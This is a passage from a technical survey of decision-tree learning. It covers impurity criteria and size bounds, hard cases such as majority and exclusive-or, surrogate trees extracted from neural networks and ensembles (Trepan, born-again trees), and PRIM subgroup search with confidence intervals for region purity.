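The same argument works for entropy and for a criterion that Kearns and Mansour proposed, 2√(q(1 − q)). The criteria differ most in leaves that are nearly pure, where q is small. In the table, c is a constant that may differ from row to row.

| Criterion | Impurity of a nearly pure leaf | Guaranteed drop | Splits that suffice for error ε |
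|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | about 4q | about 16γ²q² | (1/ε)^(c/(γ²ε²)) |
| Entropy | about q log(1/q) | about γ²q | (1/ε)^(c log(1/ε)/γ²) |
| New criterion | about 2√q | about γ²√q/2 | (1/ε)^(c/γ²) |

Under the new criterion, each split removes at least a fixed fraction of the leaf's impurity, about γ²/4. Under Gini, the guaranteed fraction is about 4γ²q, which shrinks as the leaf gets purer. The last few percentage points of purity therefore take the most splits in the Gini bound.

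For fixed γ and ε, none of the three bounds depends on the number of features or records. For example, if there is always a test with an error of at most 49%, a tree of constant size can bring the error down to 1%.

However, the constant can be enormous. For the new criterion, the proof gives (1/ε)^(32/γ²) splits. With an advantage γ of 0.15 and a target error ε of 10%, that is about 10^1422 splits, whereas a tree grown on 1,000 loans can have at most 999, so the formulas can't usefully predict the size of a particular tree.

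Kearns and Mansour prove upper bounds for Gini and entropy without matching lower bounds, so their results don't show that Gini needs larger trees. Their assumption is also hard to check in advance. They point out that a weaker version, which is enough for the proof, holds exactly when the tree's error falls quickly. The assumption is therefore closer to a description of the tables on which greedy trees do well than to an independent explanation of why they do well.

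Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) prove in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* that a tree of about the same size as in the Gini bound still reaches error ε when an adversary replaces some of the records with arbitrary ones, provided the replaced share is at most a constant times εγ. With an error target of 10% and an advantage of 0.15, this limit is a constant times 1.5%. If the share is only slightly above the limit, there are tables for which the tree must grow exponentially in the number of features.

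### What happened in experiments

In 1996, Kearns, Mansour and Thomas Dietterich tested the new criterion by using it in place of entropy in C4.5. Kearns's *Boosting Theory Towards Practice* describes the improvements in accuracy and tree size as small but statistically significant. On nine two-class problems, the unpruned trees were 3% to 28% smaller than with entropy in eight cases and slightly larger in one. After pruning, the error on new records was lower in eight cases, but only three of the nine differences were individually significant, and one of those favored entropy. The new criterion did better overall, as the proofs suggested, but by far less than the gap between the bounds.

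The three researchers also compared C4.5 with AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many tests in a weighted vote. AdaBoost needs at most ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) tests to reach error ε on the training records. For an advantage γ of 0.15 and a target error ε of 10%, that is 52 tests. In theory, AdaBoost should easily beat any single tree, but the two methods had similar accuracy on many problems.

The explanation was that the advantage, γ, can change during training on the same table. AdaBoost gives more weight to the records it has got wrong, so its task gets harder. On the three problems where the researchers measured the advantage, AdaBoost's fell below 0.05 within 40 rounds. The tree's advantage was lowest near the root and then rose or held steady, because records that have passed the same tests are more alike and easier to separate. For a greedy tree, the weak hypothesis assumption is therefore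 most likely to fail at the first few splits, as it does for exclusive-or.

### Rules that no small tree can express

Some rules need an enormous tree, whichever algorithm builds it. The standard example is the majority function, which is positive when more than half of an odd number n of yes-or-no features are "yes". Although the rule is simple to state, a tree needs separate branches for the many combinations of features that form a majority.

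For three features, a tree can test the first two and stop if they agree. If they disagree, it must test the third. This gives two leaves at depth two and four at depth three, or six in total. In general, a path cannot end until (n + 1)/2 of its answers are the same, because until then the remaining features could decide the outcome either way. Counting the paths gives C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) leaves, the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items. That is 20 leaves for five features and 705,432 for 21. With 21 features, every path rule has between 11 and 21 conditions.

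Accepting errors reduces the number of splits less than one might hope. Suppose all combinations of the 21 features are equally common, and a tree checks only some of the features and predicts the class that most of them indicate.

| Features the tree counts | Leaves | Share of records predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 20 | 67% |
| 11 | 924 | 77% |
| 17 | 48,620 | 87% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 100% |

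Kearns and Mansour note that any tree with an error below 25% on the majority function needs a number of leaves exponential in the number of features. The weak hypothesis assumption still holds. With 21 features, at least 11 agree with the majority on every record, so however the records are weighted, some feature is right at least 11/21 of the time, or about 52%. Kearns and Mansour call the limitation "entirely representational" because it comes from writing the answer as a tree.

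Even the smallest exact tree for majority is very large, so greedy search isn't the cause of its size. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) cites a 2004 proof by Amos Fiat and Dmitry Pechyony that a greedy heuristic builds an exact tree of the smallest possible size for linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff. Majority is one of these functions. With 21 features, a tree would need only two leaves if one split could test whether at least 11 are true, but each split tests a single feature.

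A large surrogate tree is weak evidence that the model it explains is complicated. If a bank scores applicants by adding up points from many columns, for example, a tree may need thousands of rules to reproduce a policy that fits on a card.

A related construction, based on ideas of Yoav Freund, shows that the bound for the new criterion is the best possible for any method that produces a tree. Suppose the only available test is right with probability 1/2 + γ, independently each time the tree uses it. The best strategy is to repeat the test and take the majority result. With γ = 0.1, reducing the error to 10% takes about 40 repetitions. Each path through the tree then has only 40 tests, but a complete tree of that depth has about a trillion leaves.

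### Small trees that greedy search misses

In other cases a small tree exists but greedy search fails to find it, as with the four-leaf tree for exclusive-or. Suppose the table has n features, only two of which matter, and all combinations of values are equally common. Then no split at the root reduces impurity, whatever the impurity function, and the algorithm may grow on the order of 2 to the power n leaves before it does better than a coin toss. For 20 features, that is about a million leaves.

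Changing the impurity function can't solve this problem. Kearns cites a broader 1994 result by Avrim Blum and colleagues, which shows that no method can efficiently learn every small tree if it works only by estimating probabilities, such as the share of records that reach a node or the share of each class there. Kearns concludes that if a powerful algorithm for the task exists, it must look nothing like CART or C4.5.

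In 2019, Blanc, Lange and Tan analyzed a greedy heuristic that uses a different score, a feature's influence, which is the probability that flipping the feature changes the label of a random record. At each step, the heuristic takes each leaf's most influential feature, multiplies its influence by the probability of reaching the leaf, and makes the split with the highest result. In exclusive-or, both relevant features have an influence of 1 and the others have an influence of 0, so the heuristic builds the four-leaf tree with no unnecessary splits.

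Calculating influence usually requires the label of an altered record, which may not be in the table. An analyst explaining a bank's network can get the label by running the network on the altered record, but an analyst studying real defaults cannot find out whether the same borrower would have repaid with a different income.

The proof resembles the one by Kearns and Mansour, but it assumes that a small tree exists instead of making the assumption about γ. If a tree with s leaves computes the label exactly, some feature has an influence of at least v/log₂ s, where v = 4q(1 − q) and q is the share of positive records. For example, if half the records are positive and a tree with 16 leaves computes the label exactly, some feature has an influence of at least 1/4. This lower bound on influence guarantees a minimum amount of progress from each split.

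The resulting tree has at most s^(c log(s/ε) log(1/ε)) leaves. Blanc and colleagues also found functions for which the greedy heuristic needs roughly s^(log s) leaves, ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponent. By that formula, the heuristic would need 16⁴ = 65,536 leaves to match a 16-leaf tree, and 64⁶, or about 69 billion, to match a 64-leaf tree. If the tree must be exact, the number of leaves is exponential in s in the worst case.

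Unlike exclusive-or, many real relationships are monotone, meaning that raising a feature pushes the prediction in only one direction, as more debt might always make default more likely. For monotone functions with yes-or-no features that are equally likely to take either value, the most influential feature is also the one that lowers impurity most, so the results also apply to ordinary greedy trees. Blanc and colleagues disproved Fiat and Pechyony's conjecture that greedy trees are close to the smallest possible size for all monotone functions.

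*Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) proves upper and lower bounds on the size of greedy trees for monotone functions that no small tree fits exactly. With any of the usual impurity functions, a greedy tree with about s^(log s/ε²) leaves comes within ε of the error of the best s-leaf tree. But for some monotone functions, an s-leaf tree has an error of at most 1%, while a greedy tree needs roughly s^(log s) leaves to get its error down to even 49%. Someone who grew a moderate-sized greedy tree on such a table would conclude that the features were almost useless. A failed greedy tree is therefore poor evidence that no short set of rules exists, even when the function involves no exclusive-or.

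### Looking at several features together

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, offered a way around the impossibility result that needs only random labelled records. Their criterion measures how well a feature predicts the label in combination with others. Features and labels take the values +1 and −1. For every set S of at most d features that includes feature i, the algorithm multiplies the features in S together, multiplies the result by the label, and averages over the records. The score of feature i is

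Σ (1 − δ)^|S| × (average for S)²

where |S| is the number of features in the set and δ is a small number that makes larger sets count less. In exclusive-or, the product of A and B either equals the label on every record or is its opposite on every record. The pair therefore adds (1 − δ)² to the scores of both features, while irrelevant features score zero.

If the best s-leaf tree has error e, this algorithm builds a tree with error at most a constant times e, plus ε. That tree has about s^((log s)²/ε²) leaves, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. The guarantee holds for every yes-or-no function, provided all combinations of features are equally common.

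The general guarantee requires a lot of computation. For 16 leaves and an ε of 0.1, the settings in the proof call for sets of more than 60 features. In a table with 20 columns, that means checking every possible set, about a million in all. Checking only the 190 pairs would be much faster and would catch exclusive-or, but it would miss patterns that depend on three features at once, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

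More recently, Moakhar and colleagues extended the 2019 analysis of the influence heuristic to tables where combinations need not be equally common. Each feature can have its own share of "yes" answers, as long as the features are independent. Their bound uses the depth D of the best tree and its average depth Δ, which is the average number of tests a record goes through. When the best tree is complete, the greedy tree has at most (e/ε)^(ΔD) leaves, where e here is the constant 2.718. For a complete tree with 16 leaves and an error target of 10%, this comes to about 10²³. A table with 20 yes-or-no features has only about a million distinct records, so the bound gives no information there. It is useful for showing how the size grows, and that the growth does not depend on the number of irrelevant features.

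Independence is a strong assumption for a table in which income and debt tend to rise and fall together. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives an algorithm that checks its sample before relying on the assumption that all combinations of values are equally common. If the sample passes, the algorithm returns a tree with a guaranteed bound on its error, in quasi-polynomial time. If the sample fails, the algorithm can stop without returning a tree, which would probably happen with most real loan tables.

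## Fitting trees to other models, from 1995

A surrogate tree is fitted to the output of another model, such as a bank's neural network, so it need not run short of labelled records as it gets deeper. An analyst can generate as many loan applications as needed and label each one with the network's prediction. *Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022) calls the model the teacher, the tree the student, and the generated records pseudo-data.

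The loan table had about 31 loans per leaf at depth five, but the analyst can generate 1,000 records for each leaf and measure closely how often the network predicts default there. The extra records add nothing to what the bank knows about real borrowers, since the network learned from the same 1,000 loans, and the labels now include the network's mistakes. The methods differ mostly in how they choose which records to generate.

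### Trepan

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented Trepan, an algorithm that fits a tree to a trained neural network. Many earlier methods for extracting rules required a particular network architecture or training procedure. Trepan only has to run the network, so it also works for other classifiers. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) applied it to a network that forecast an exchange rate and another that controlled elevators.

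The network serves as an oracle, a source of labels for any record the algorithm asks about. Trepan works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training records and replace their true labels with its predictions.
2. Put the root in a queue of nodes to split.
3. Take from the queue the node where the tree and the network disagree on the most records.
4. Generate records that would reach this node until it has at least a set number, and label them with the network.
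5. Find the best single-feature split by C4.5's gain ratio, then try to extend it to a test on several features.
6. For each child, check whether the network predicts the same class for nearly all records there. If so, make it a leaf. If not, add it to the queue.
7. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

Step 3 scores each node by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all records that arrive at the node and fidelity is measured on those records. Suppose one leaf receives 30% of records and matches the network on 70% of them, while another receives 60% and matches on 90%. Their scores are 0.09 and 0.06, so Trepan splits the smaller leaf first. Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next, which makes no difference if the tree can grow to its full size. But under a limit of 15 splits, such an algorithm could use all of them in one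 branch. The score measures how much fidelity a node could gain, but a high score doesn't guarantee that any available split will achieve that gain.

The records in step 4 must satisfy every test on the path from the root. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, using the training frequencies for categories and a smoothed distribution of the training values for numbers, so it can pair a tiny income with an enormous loan even if no real applicant has both. Craven partly corrects for this by re-estimating a feature's distribution from the training records that reach a node, if a statistical test shows that it differs from the distribution higher in the tree.

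Craven also considered drawing records evenly from the whole space of possible inputs, which would suit an analyst who wants the tree to be equally faithful everywhere. Craven chose to imitate the real data because a concise tree often cannot match a network everywhere, and it is better for the mismatches to occur where records are rare. The tree's fidelity then depends on the population it was fitted for, so a bank that moves into a new market can't assume the tree will be as faithful there.

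### Splits on several conditions

The tests in step 5 are m-of-n splits, which a record passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. An example is "at least two of: high debt, income at most 20,000, under a year in the job". A single m-of-n split can express a majority function on any number of features, so it can replace a very large tree of single-feature splits.

Trying every combination of conditions would take too long, so Trepan builds the test one condition at a time. It starts from the best single condition, such as high debt. At each step it adds a condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one, whichever gives the better gain ratio. For example, it could go from "high debt" to "both high debt and low income", and then to "two of high debt, low income and a new job". This search is greedy, like the growth of the tree, and can miss the best combination.

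These splits make the tree smaller but harder to read. A leaf's region is no longer a box, and a reader following a path rule may have to count conditions at every step. Craven and Shavlik therefore report two measures of size, the number of splits and the number of conditions listed in them.

In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 records to choose each split. It made a node a leaf once there was 95% confidence that the network would give at least 95% of the records there the same class. By an exact calculation, 59 generated records with the same prediction are enough, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

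### What Trepan's trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on records of heart disease, two kinds of DNA sequence and votes in the US Congress. They trained C4.5 on the true labels and used cross-validation to set the amount of pruning. All accuracy and fidelity figures come from records not used in training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 splits | Trepan splits |
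|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. So a tree fitted to a good model can predict real outcomes better than a tree fitted to the outcomes. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for medical costs had no such advantage, so an analyst can't count on getting one.

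The protein-coding result looks the most impressive, with ten splits for Trepan and 155 for C4.5. Some of the difference comes from Trepan's use of m-of-n splits, since its ten splits list 36 conditions in total, while each of C4.5's lists only one. But m-of-n splits cannot be the whole explanation, because a program called ID2-of-3, which also uses them but learns from the true labels, produced 66 splits with 455 conditions and an accuracy of 90.9%. Trepan was also limited to 15 splits, while the other programs had no limit. The experiment does not show how accurate C4.5 would have been with a tree of ten splits.

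With two classes, the fidelity and the two accuracies for protein coding imply that, of the cases the network gets wrong, Trepan's tree repeats the error in about 58% and classifies the other 42% correctly. The tree summarizes the network's predictions well but would be a poor tool for finding where the network goes wrong.

### Born-again trees and the problem of reaching deep nodes

In 1996, Leo Breiman, one of CART's developers, and Nong Shang applied the same idea to tree ensembles, in which many trees vote on each prediction. An ensemble is usually more accurate than one tree but much harder to read. Given a probability distribution over the inputs, they wanted to "find the tree that best represents f(x)", where f is the model's prediction (quoted in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, 2023). They used the ensemble to create a new data set and grew a single "born-again" tree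 on it.

Their method generated records for the whole table and discarded those that did not reach the node being examined. This works near the root, but in a balanced tree only one record in 1,024 reaches a given node at depth ten, so finding 1,000 records for that node takes about a million attempts.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this waste by drawing records directly from the node's box. They first model the training data as a mixture of clusters, where each feature within a cluster follows its own normal distribution, independently of the others. The clusters capture some of the dependence between features that Trepan misses, since one cluster can have high incomes and large loans while another has low incomes and small loans.

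To draw a record for a node, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster meets the conditions on the path to that node, picks a cluster in proportion to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of the cluster's bell curve that the path allows. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to a cluster with a mean income of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000, and 40% to one with a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. If a node requires an income above 25,000, about 15.9% of the first cluster and 99.4% of the second qualify, which gives weights of 0.6 × 0.159 = 0.095 and 0.4 × 0.994 = 0.398. The algorithm therefore draws about 19% of the node's records from the first cluster and 81% from the second. Every record it draws meets the income condition, so it discards none.

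### The exact greedy tree

Because the supply of records is unlimited, Bastani and colleagues can define their algorithm's target, the exact greedy tree. This is the tree CART's method would grow using the true probability of each prediction in every box instead of an estimate from a sample. At each step, the method splits the leaf that offers the largest drop in Gini impurity, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf.

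They prove that the extracted tree converges to this one. For any ε and δ above zero, if the number of records n per split is large enough, the two trees agree on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the inputs have a bounded range and a continuous, bounded density, and that every node has a single best split.

The theorem covers only sampling error. Even the exact greedy tree may match the model poorly or be much larger than the best tree. The theorem also assumes a single best split, which rules out exclusive-or, where every first split ties, and it does not give a value for n. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, keep generating records until a repeat of the procedure would probably choose the same split, and find that two nearly equal splits can require a very large number of records. An analyst who stops earlier may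 get a different tree on the next run.

The extra records helped. Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than CART trees trained on the model's predictions for the original records only, in all 12 comparisons. For classifiers, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. A random forest is an ensemble of trees that differ because each is trained on a random selection of the data and features. For a forest trained on 569 breast cancer records, their tree scored 0.957 and the CART tree 0.945. For a forest trained on 97 prostate cancer records, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818.

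### What people found by reading the trees

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about extracted rules. Some questions were about a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes from diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics. The students saw a tree with 31 nodes and a rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides the prediction. They answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger than the list. When asked which part of the rule list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

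The researchers then checked the answers to four questions that they could also put to the forest. The answers from the tree matched the forest's all four times, and those from the rule list matched three times. The study shows that people trained in machine learning can read a tree of this size, but not how well doctors or loan officers would do, which other user studies address.

The most useful finding came from the branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. There, the tree predicted a low risk of diabetes for anyone with one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and a high risk for the rest. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known link to diabetes. Patients with such a diagnosis had seen a doctor in the past year, and the physician suggested that the doctor may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The data fit this explanation,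 since patients in the group with no earlier visits had a higher rate of diabetes than those with one visit. A hospital that relied on the forest might stop preventive care for patients whose risk was low because of that care.

This pattern could mislead in the same way as the asthma rule for pneumonia patients. The physician's explanation remains a plausible hypothesis, but the pattern was present in both the forest and the data. A ranking of features by overall importance would not have revealed it, because none of the features in this branch was in the forest's top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients and −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

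The diabetes example calls for caution because the forest's F1 on the true outcomes was only 0.24. About 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, and if the test records had the same rate, labelling every patient high-risk would have scored 0.21. The forest had learned little about who would get diabetes, even if the tree described the forest well.

In a shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same researchers planted an error to see if the trees would expose it. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but included a feature that reveals the outcome, the time until the cancer returned. This feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and was the first split in six, even though each tree had only seven nodes.

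They also examined forests that predicted students' grades using gender as one feature. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. In those seven forests, the average predicted grades for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. In the other three, they differed by 0.11 to 0.32. The trees tended to include gender when its effect was large, but a forest could treat men and women differently even when its tree omitted gender, so a small surrogate is better at showing that a model uses a feature than at showing that it doesn't.

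### Turning an ensemble into one identical tree

All these methods produce approximations. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) instead looks for the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction as the ensemble on every possible input. Such a tree exists because an ensemble with single-feature splits divides the input space into boxes. One could build a tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. For ten trees with eight leaves each, the result would have about a billion leaves (8^10) and a depth of 30.

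To find a smaller one, the algorithm collects every threshold that the ensemble uses. If there are three thresholds for income, two for debt and one for job tenure, they divide the space into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells. The ensemble's prediction is constant within each cell. The algorithm then finds the smallest depth that each box of neighbouring cells requires:

- If the ensemble predicts the same class in all of the box's cells, the depth is zero.
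- Otherwise, try every threshold that cuts the box in two. Each cut gives a depth of 1 plus the larger of the depths of the two parts, and the smallest result is the answer.

The parts are boxes too, so the algorithm stores each answer and reuses it. This example has 180 boxes, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

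They applied the method to forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three, after dividing each numerical feature into ten levels. The last column shows the results after also removing any split with no training records on one side.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree of least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
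| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Pima diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

For the pulsar data, a tree with only 12 leaves reproduces the forest exactly, so the forest is simpler than it looked. For the breast cancer data, the shallowest tree that reproduces the forest exactly has 2,279 leaves, although the table has only 683 records. Most of these leaves must therefore cover combinations of values that no record has, including some that are impossible.

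Pruning these parts away reduced the average tree from 567 leaves to 33. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training record, but it is no longer guaranteed to match it on other inputs. Its average accuracy on new records was 80.3%, against 80.4% for the forest. The pruned tree is good enough for a bank that wants to describe its usual applicants, but an auditor who wants to know how the model would treat an unusual applicant needs the exact tree, because that applicant may fall in one of the discarded leaves.

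An exact tree that is too large to read as a whole can still explain single predictions. The least-depth trees had an average depth of 9.3, so the path rule for one person has at most about nine conditions. The forest gives the same prediction to everyone who meets those conditions.

Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes for breast cancer and under 20 seconds for each of the other data sets. A faster version, which picks splits from a random sample of cells and then proves that each leaf contains only one prediction, took about a second at most. Its trees also match the ensemble exactly, but have about 20% more leaves than necessary. An exact match may not be feasible for a neural network, which does not divide its inputs into a manageable number of boxes.

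### From readable trees to fast ensembles

Since about 2022, researchers have been able to use tabular foundation models as teachers. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. To classify a new record, it takes the record and the user's whole labelled table as input and predicts the class without further training. This makes it accurate on small tables but slow to run.

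Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes one such model, for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features, and a proprietary program that converts it into a small neural network or tree ensemble for a given table. The converted model is meant to predict quickly and fit into a company's existing software. Prior Labs also mentions users who can deploy only certain kinds of model because of regulation or a need for interpretability. A tree ensemble may satisfy a rule about model types, but it does not give these users a short set of conditions to read.

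*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) fits tree ensembles to four tabular foundation models on 153 data sets and scores them by AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | Average AUC | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, the best teacher | 0.908 | 151 ms on a graphics processor |
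| XGBoost ensemble fitted to TabICLv2 | 0.882 | 1.9 ms on an ordinary processor |
| CatBoost ensemble fitted to the true labels | 0.876 | 1.2 ms on an ordinary processor |

The converted model is about 80 times faster than its teacher, but it keeps only about a fifth of the teacher's advantage over CatBoost. It beat CatBoost on 51% of the data sets, and most of its gain came from data sets with 21 features or fewer. On a data set of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, the teacher scored slightly below CatBoost, and the converted model scored well below both.

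These ensembles have up to 300 trees of depth six, or as many as 19,200 leaves. They are faster than the original network and nearly as accurate, but an analyst who wants an explanation still has to fit a readable tree to either the ensemble or the network. AUC on the true labels doesn't measure fidelity to the network, so the analyst can't tell from the scores alone whether a tree fitted to the ensemble would also describe the network.

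Tanna and colleagues identify a problem that also affects readable surrogates. If a record is already in the table that the foundation model takes as input, the model can copy its label. On a data set with five classes, the model typically gives the true class of such records a probability above 99.9%. A tree fitted to these predictions would in effect be fitted to the true labels, and its high fidelity would be almost no evidence of how the model treats new records. To avoid this, they divide the table into five parts and have the model label each part with only the other four as input. The labels then come from five slightly different versions of the model, which hardly matters if the goal is speed but adds a further approximation if the tree is meant as an explanation.

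An analyst could use Trepan's procedure on a language model that classifies loan applications written out as text, because it needs only the model's predictions. Fifteen splits with 1,000 records each would take roughly 15,000 calls to the model. The wording of the instructions can change the predictions, and some settings make the model give different answers to the same application. The analyst would therefore have to choose the instructions and settings before generating any labels and keep them unchanged. The tree would describe the model only under those instructions and settings.

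## Searching for single regions, from 1999

A tree has to predict a class for every possible record, whether it imitates another model or learns from the true labels. Often people need to find only one group of records. For example, a bank that wants one group of risky loans to review by hand doesn't need to divide up the rest of the table.

Dividing all the records can even hide such a group. A tree algorithm chooses each split for its effect on both sides, and every region below that split includes it as a condition. Suppose borrowers with low incomes and new jobs usually default, whatever their debt. If the tree splits on debt first, this group is divided between two leaves, each with a longer rule and only some of the group's records.

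### Peeling a box

Friedman and Fisher (1999), in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, presented a method for finding regions where the average outcome is much higher than in the whole table. The method is PRIM, short for patient rule induction method. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average is the default rate, which is also the region's purity once more than half of its loans default. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, describe the steps:

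1. Start with a box that contains all the records.
2. For each numerical feature, consider removing a small share of the records in the box, usually 5% to 10%, from the low end or the high end.
3. Make the removal that leaves the highest average in the box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the box reaches a minimum support.
5. Try pasting thin strips back onto the sides, and keep doing so while the average rises.
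6. Plot the average against the support for all the boxes along the way, and choose one.

Pasting helps because each peel is chosen only for its immediate effect. A boundary that was best early on may be too tight after the other sides have moved.

On the loan table, peeling 5% at a time might give this invented sequence:

| Peels, roughly | Loans in the box | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
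| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 10 | 600 | 276 | 46% |
| 20 | 360 | 234 | 65% |
| 33 | 180 | 160 | 89% |
| 55 | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| 76 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The default rate climbs quickly until the box holds 180 loans, and then it levels off. The last 43 peels raise the rate by six percentage points but remove 141 of the 160 defaults still in the box. Most people would stop at 180 loans, but in PRIM the user decides where to stop.

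Small cuts make the method patient. Getting from 1,000 loans to 50 takes about 58 peels of 5%, but only four or five splits in a tree that halves its records each time. One bad peel therefore does little damage, and later peels can make up for it. The rule doesn't grow with every peel, because each numerical feature needs at most a lower and an upper limit, however often PRIM trims it.

PRIM's patience helps somewhat with exclusive-or when the features are numerical. Suppose two features range evenly from −1 to 1, and a record is positive when both have the same sign. At the start, every strip PRIM could remove is half positive, so the first peel is arbitrary. If it removes the lowest 5% of the first feature, slightly fewer of the remaining records have a negative first feature. The lowest strip of the second feature is then only 47% positive, and removing it raises the average. Each such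 cut increases the gain from the next, and the box shrinks toward the corner where both features are positive. With 1,000 records, though, a strip of 50 has a standard error of seven percentage points, so chance will decide the early cuts. With yes-or-no features, PRIM cannot peel gradually, because the only possible peel removes every record with one of the two values.

Ott and Hapfelmeier compared PRIM with CART on simulated tables of 250 to 1,000 records, in which one or two boxes had a higher average outcome. PRIM did better in the harder settings, with few records, a weak signal or more than one box, and CART did better in the simpler ones. They gave one of their two versions of PRIM the true size of the boxes, which they call overoptimistic. On real clinical data the two methods gave similar results, but PRIM required the user to make more decisions.

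Those decisions mattered in a test reported in *StatPatternRecognition*, which describes a software package for particle physics. The test had two small clusters of events hidden among evenly spread ones. A decision tree easily found the larger cluster but typically missed the smaller. PRIM could return many different boxes depending on its settings, and the most significant was the eleventh it found. PRIM finds several boxes by removing the records in each box before searching for the next, so a later box describes only the remaining records.

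### How far to trust a region's purity

The smallest box in the loan example is purer than the box of 180 loans, at 95% against 89%. It also has far less evidence behind it. The textbook 95% interval for a share p among n records, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 85% to 105% for 19 of 20, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

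(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 76% to 99% for 19 of 20, and about 83% to 93% for 160 of 180. A bank that needs a default rate of at least 80% can be fairly confident that the larger box meets that threshold, but not that the smaller one does.

Even these intervals are too optimistic, because PRIM picked the box for its high default rate, just as C4.5 picks leaves for their few errors. Suppose a search covers 500 separate regions of 20 loans each, and none of them is related to default, so the true rate is 30% everywhere. Any one region has a 0.5% chance of containing 12 or more defaults, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 500 does. The Wilson interval for 12 of 20 runs from 39% to 78%, which excludes the true rate. The bias is smaller for larger regions. With 180 loans in each, the highest default rate among the 500 would typically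 be only about 40%.

The box with 19 defaults is too extreme to be explained this way, so its loans really are riskier than average. But the data don't support the claim that they are riskier than the other loans in the larger box. A random draw of 20 of the larger box's 180 loans would have about a 32% chance of including at least 19 defaults, and PRIM chose its 20 by searching for a high default rate.

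The simplest remedy is to search one part of the table and count again in another. If the bank searches half of its loans and tests on the other half, the region is fixed before the second count, so the interval is valid. But splitting the table leaves fewer records for each step. A box with 18% support would contain about 90 test loans, and 80 defaults among them would give an interval of 81% to 94%. A box with 2% support would contain only about ten, and nine defaults would give an interval of 60% to 98%.

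Testing several regions brings back the risk of false alarms. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Under the Bonferroni adjustment that CHAID uses, with 500 regions of 20 loans each, a region would need 15 defaults to count as riskier than average. Holding out data also makes this adjustment milder, because fewer regions need testing. If the search passes only five candidates to fresh data, with 20 test loans in each, 12 defaults are enough. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported regions. This allows a few false alarms in order to find more regions that really are riskier.

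### Collecting rules from many trees

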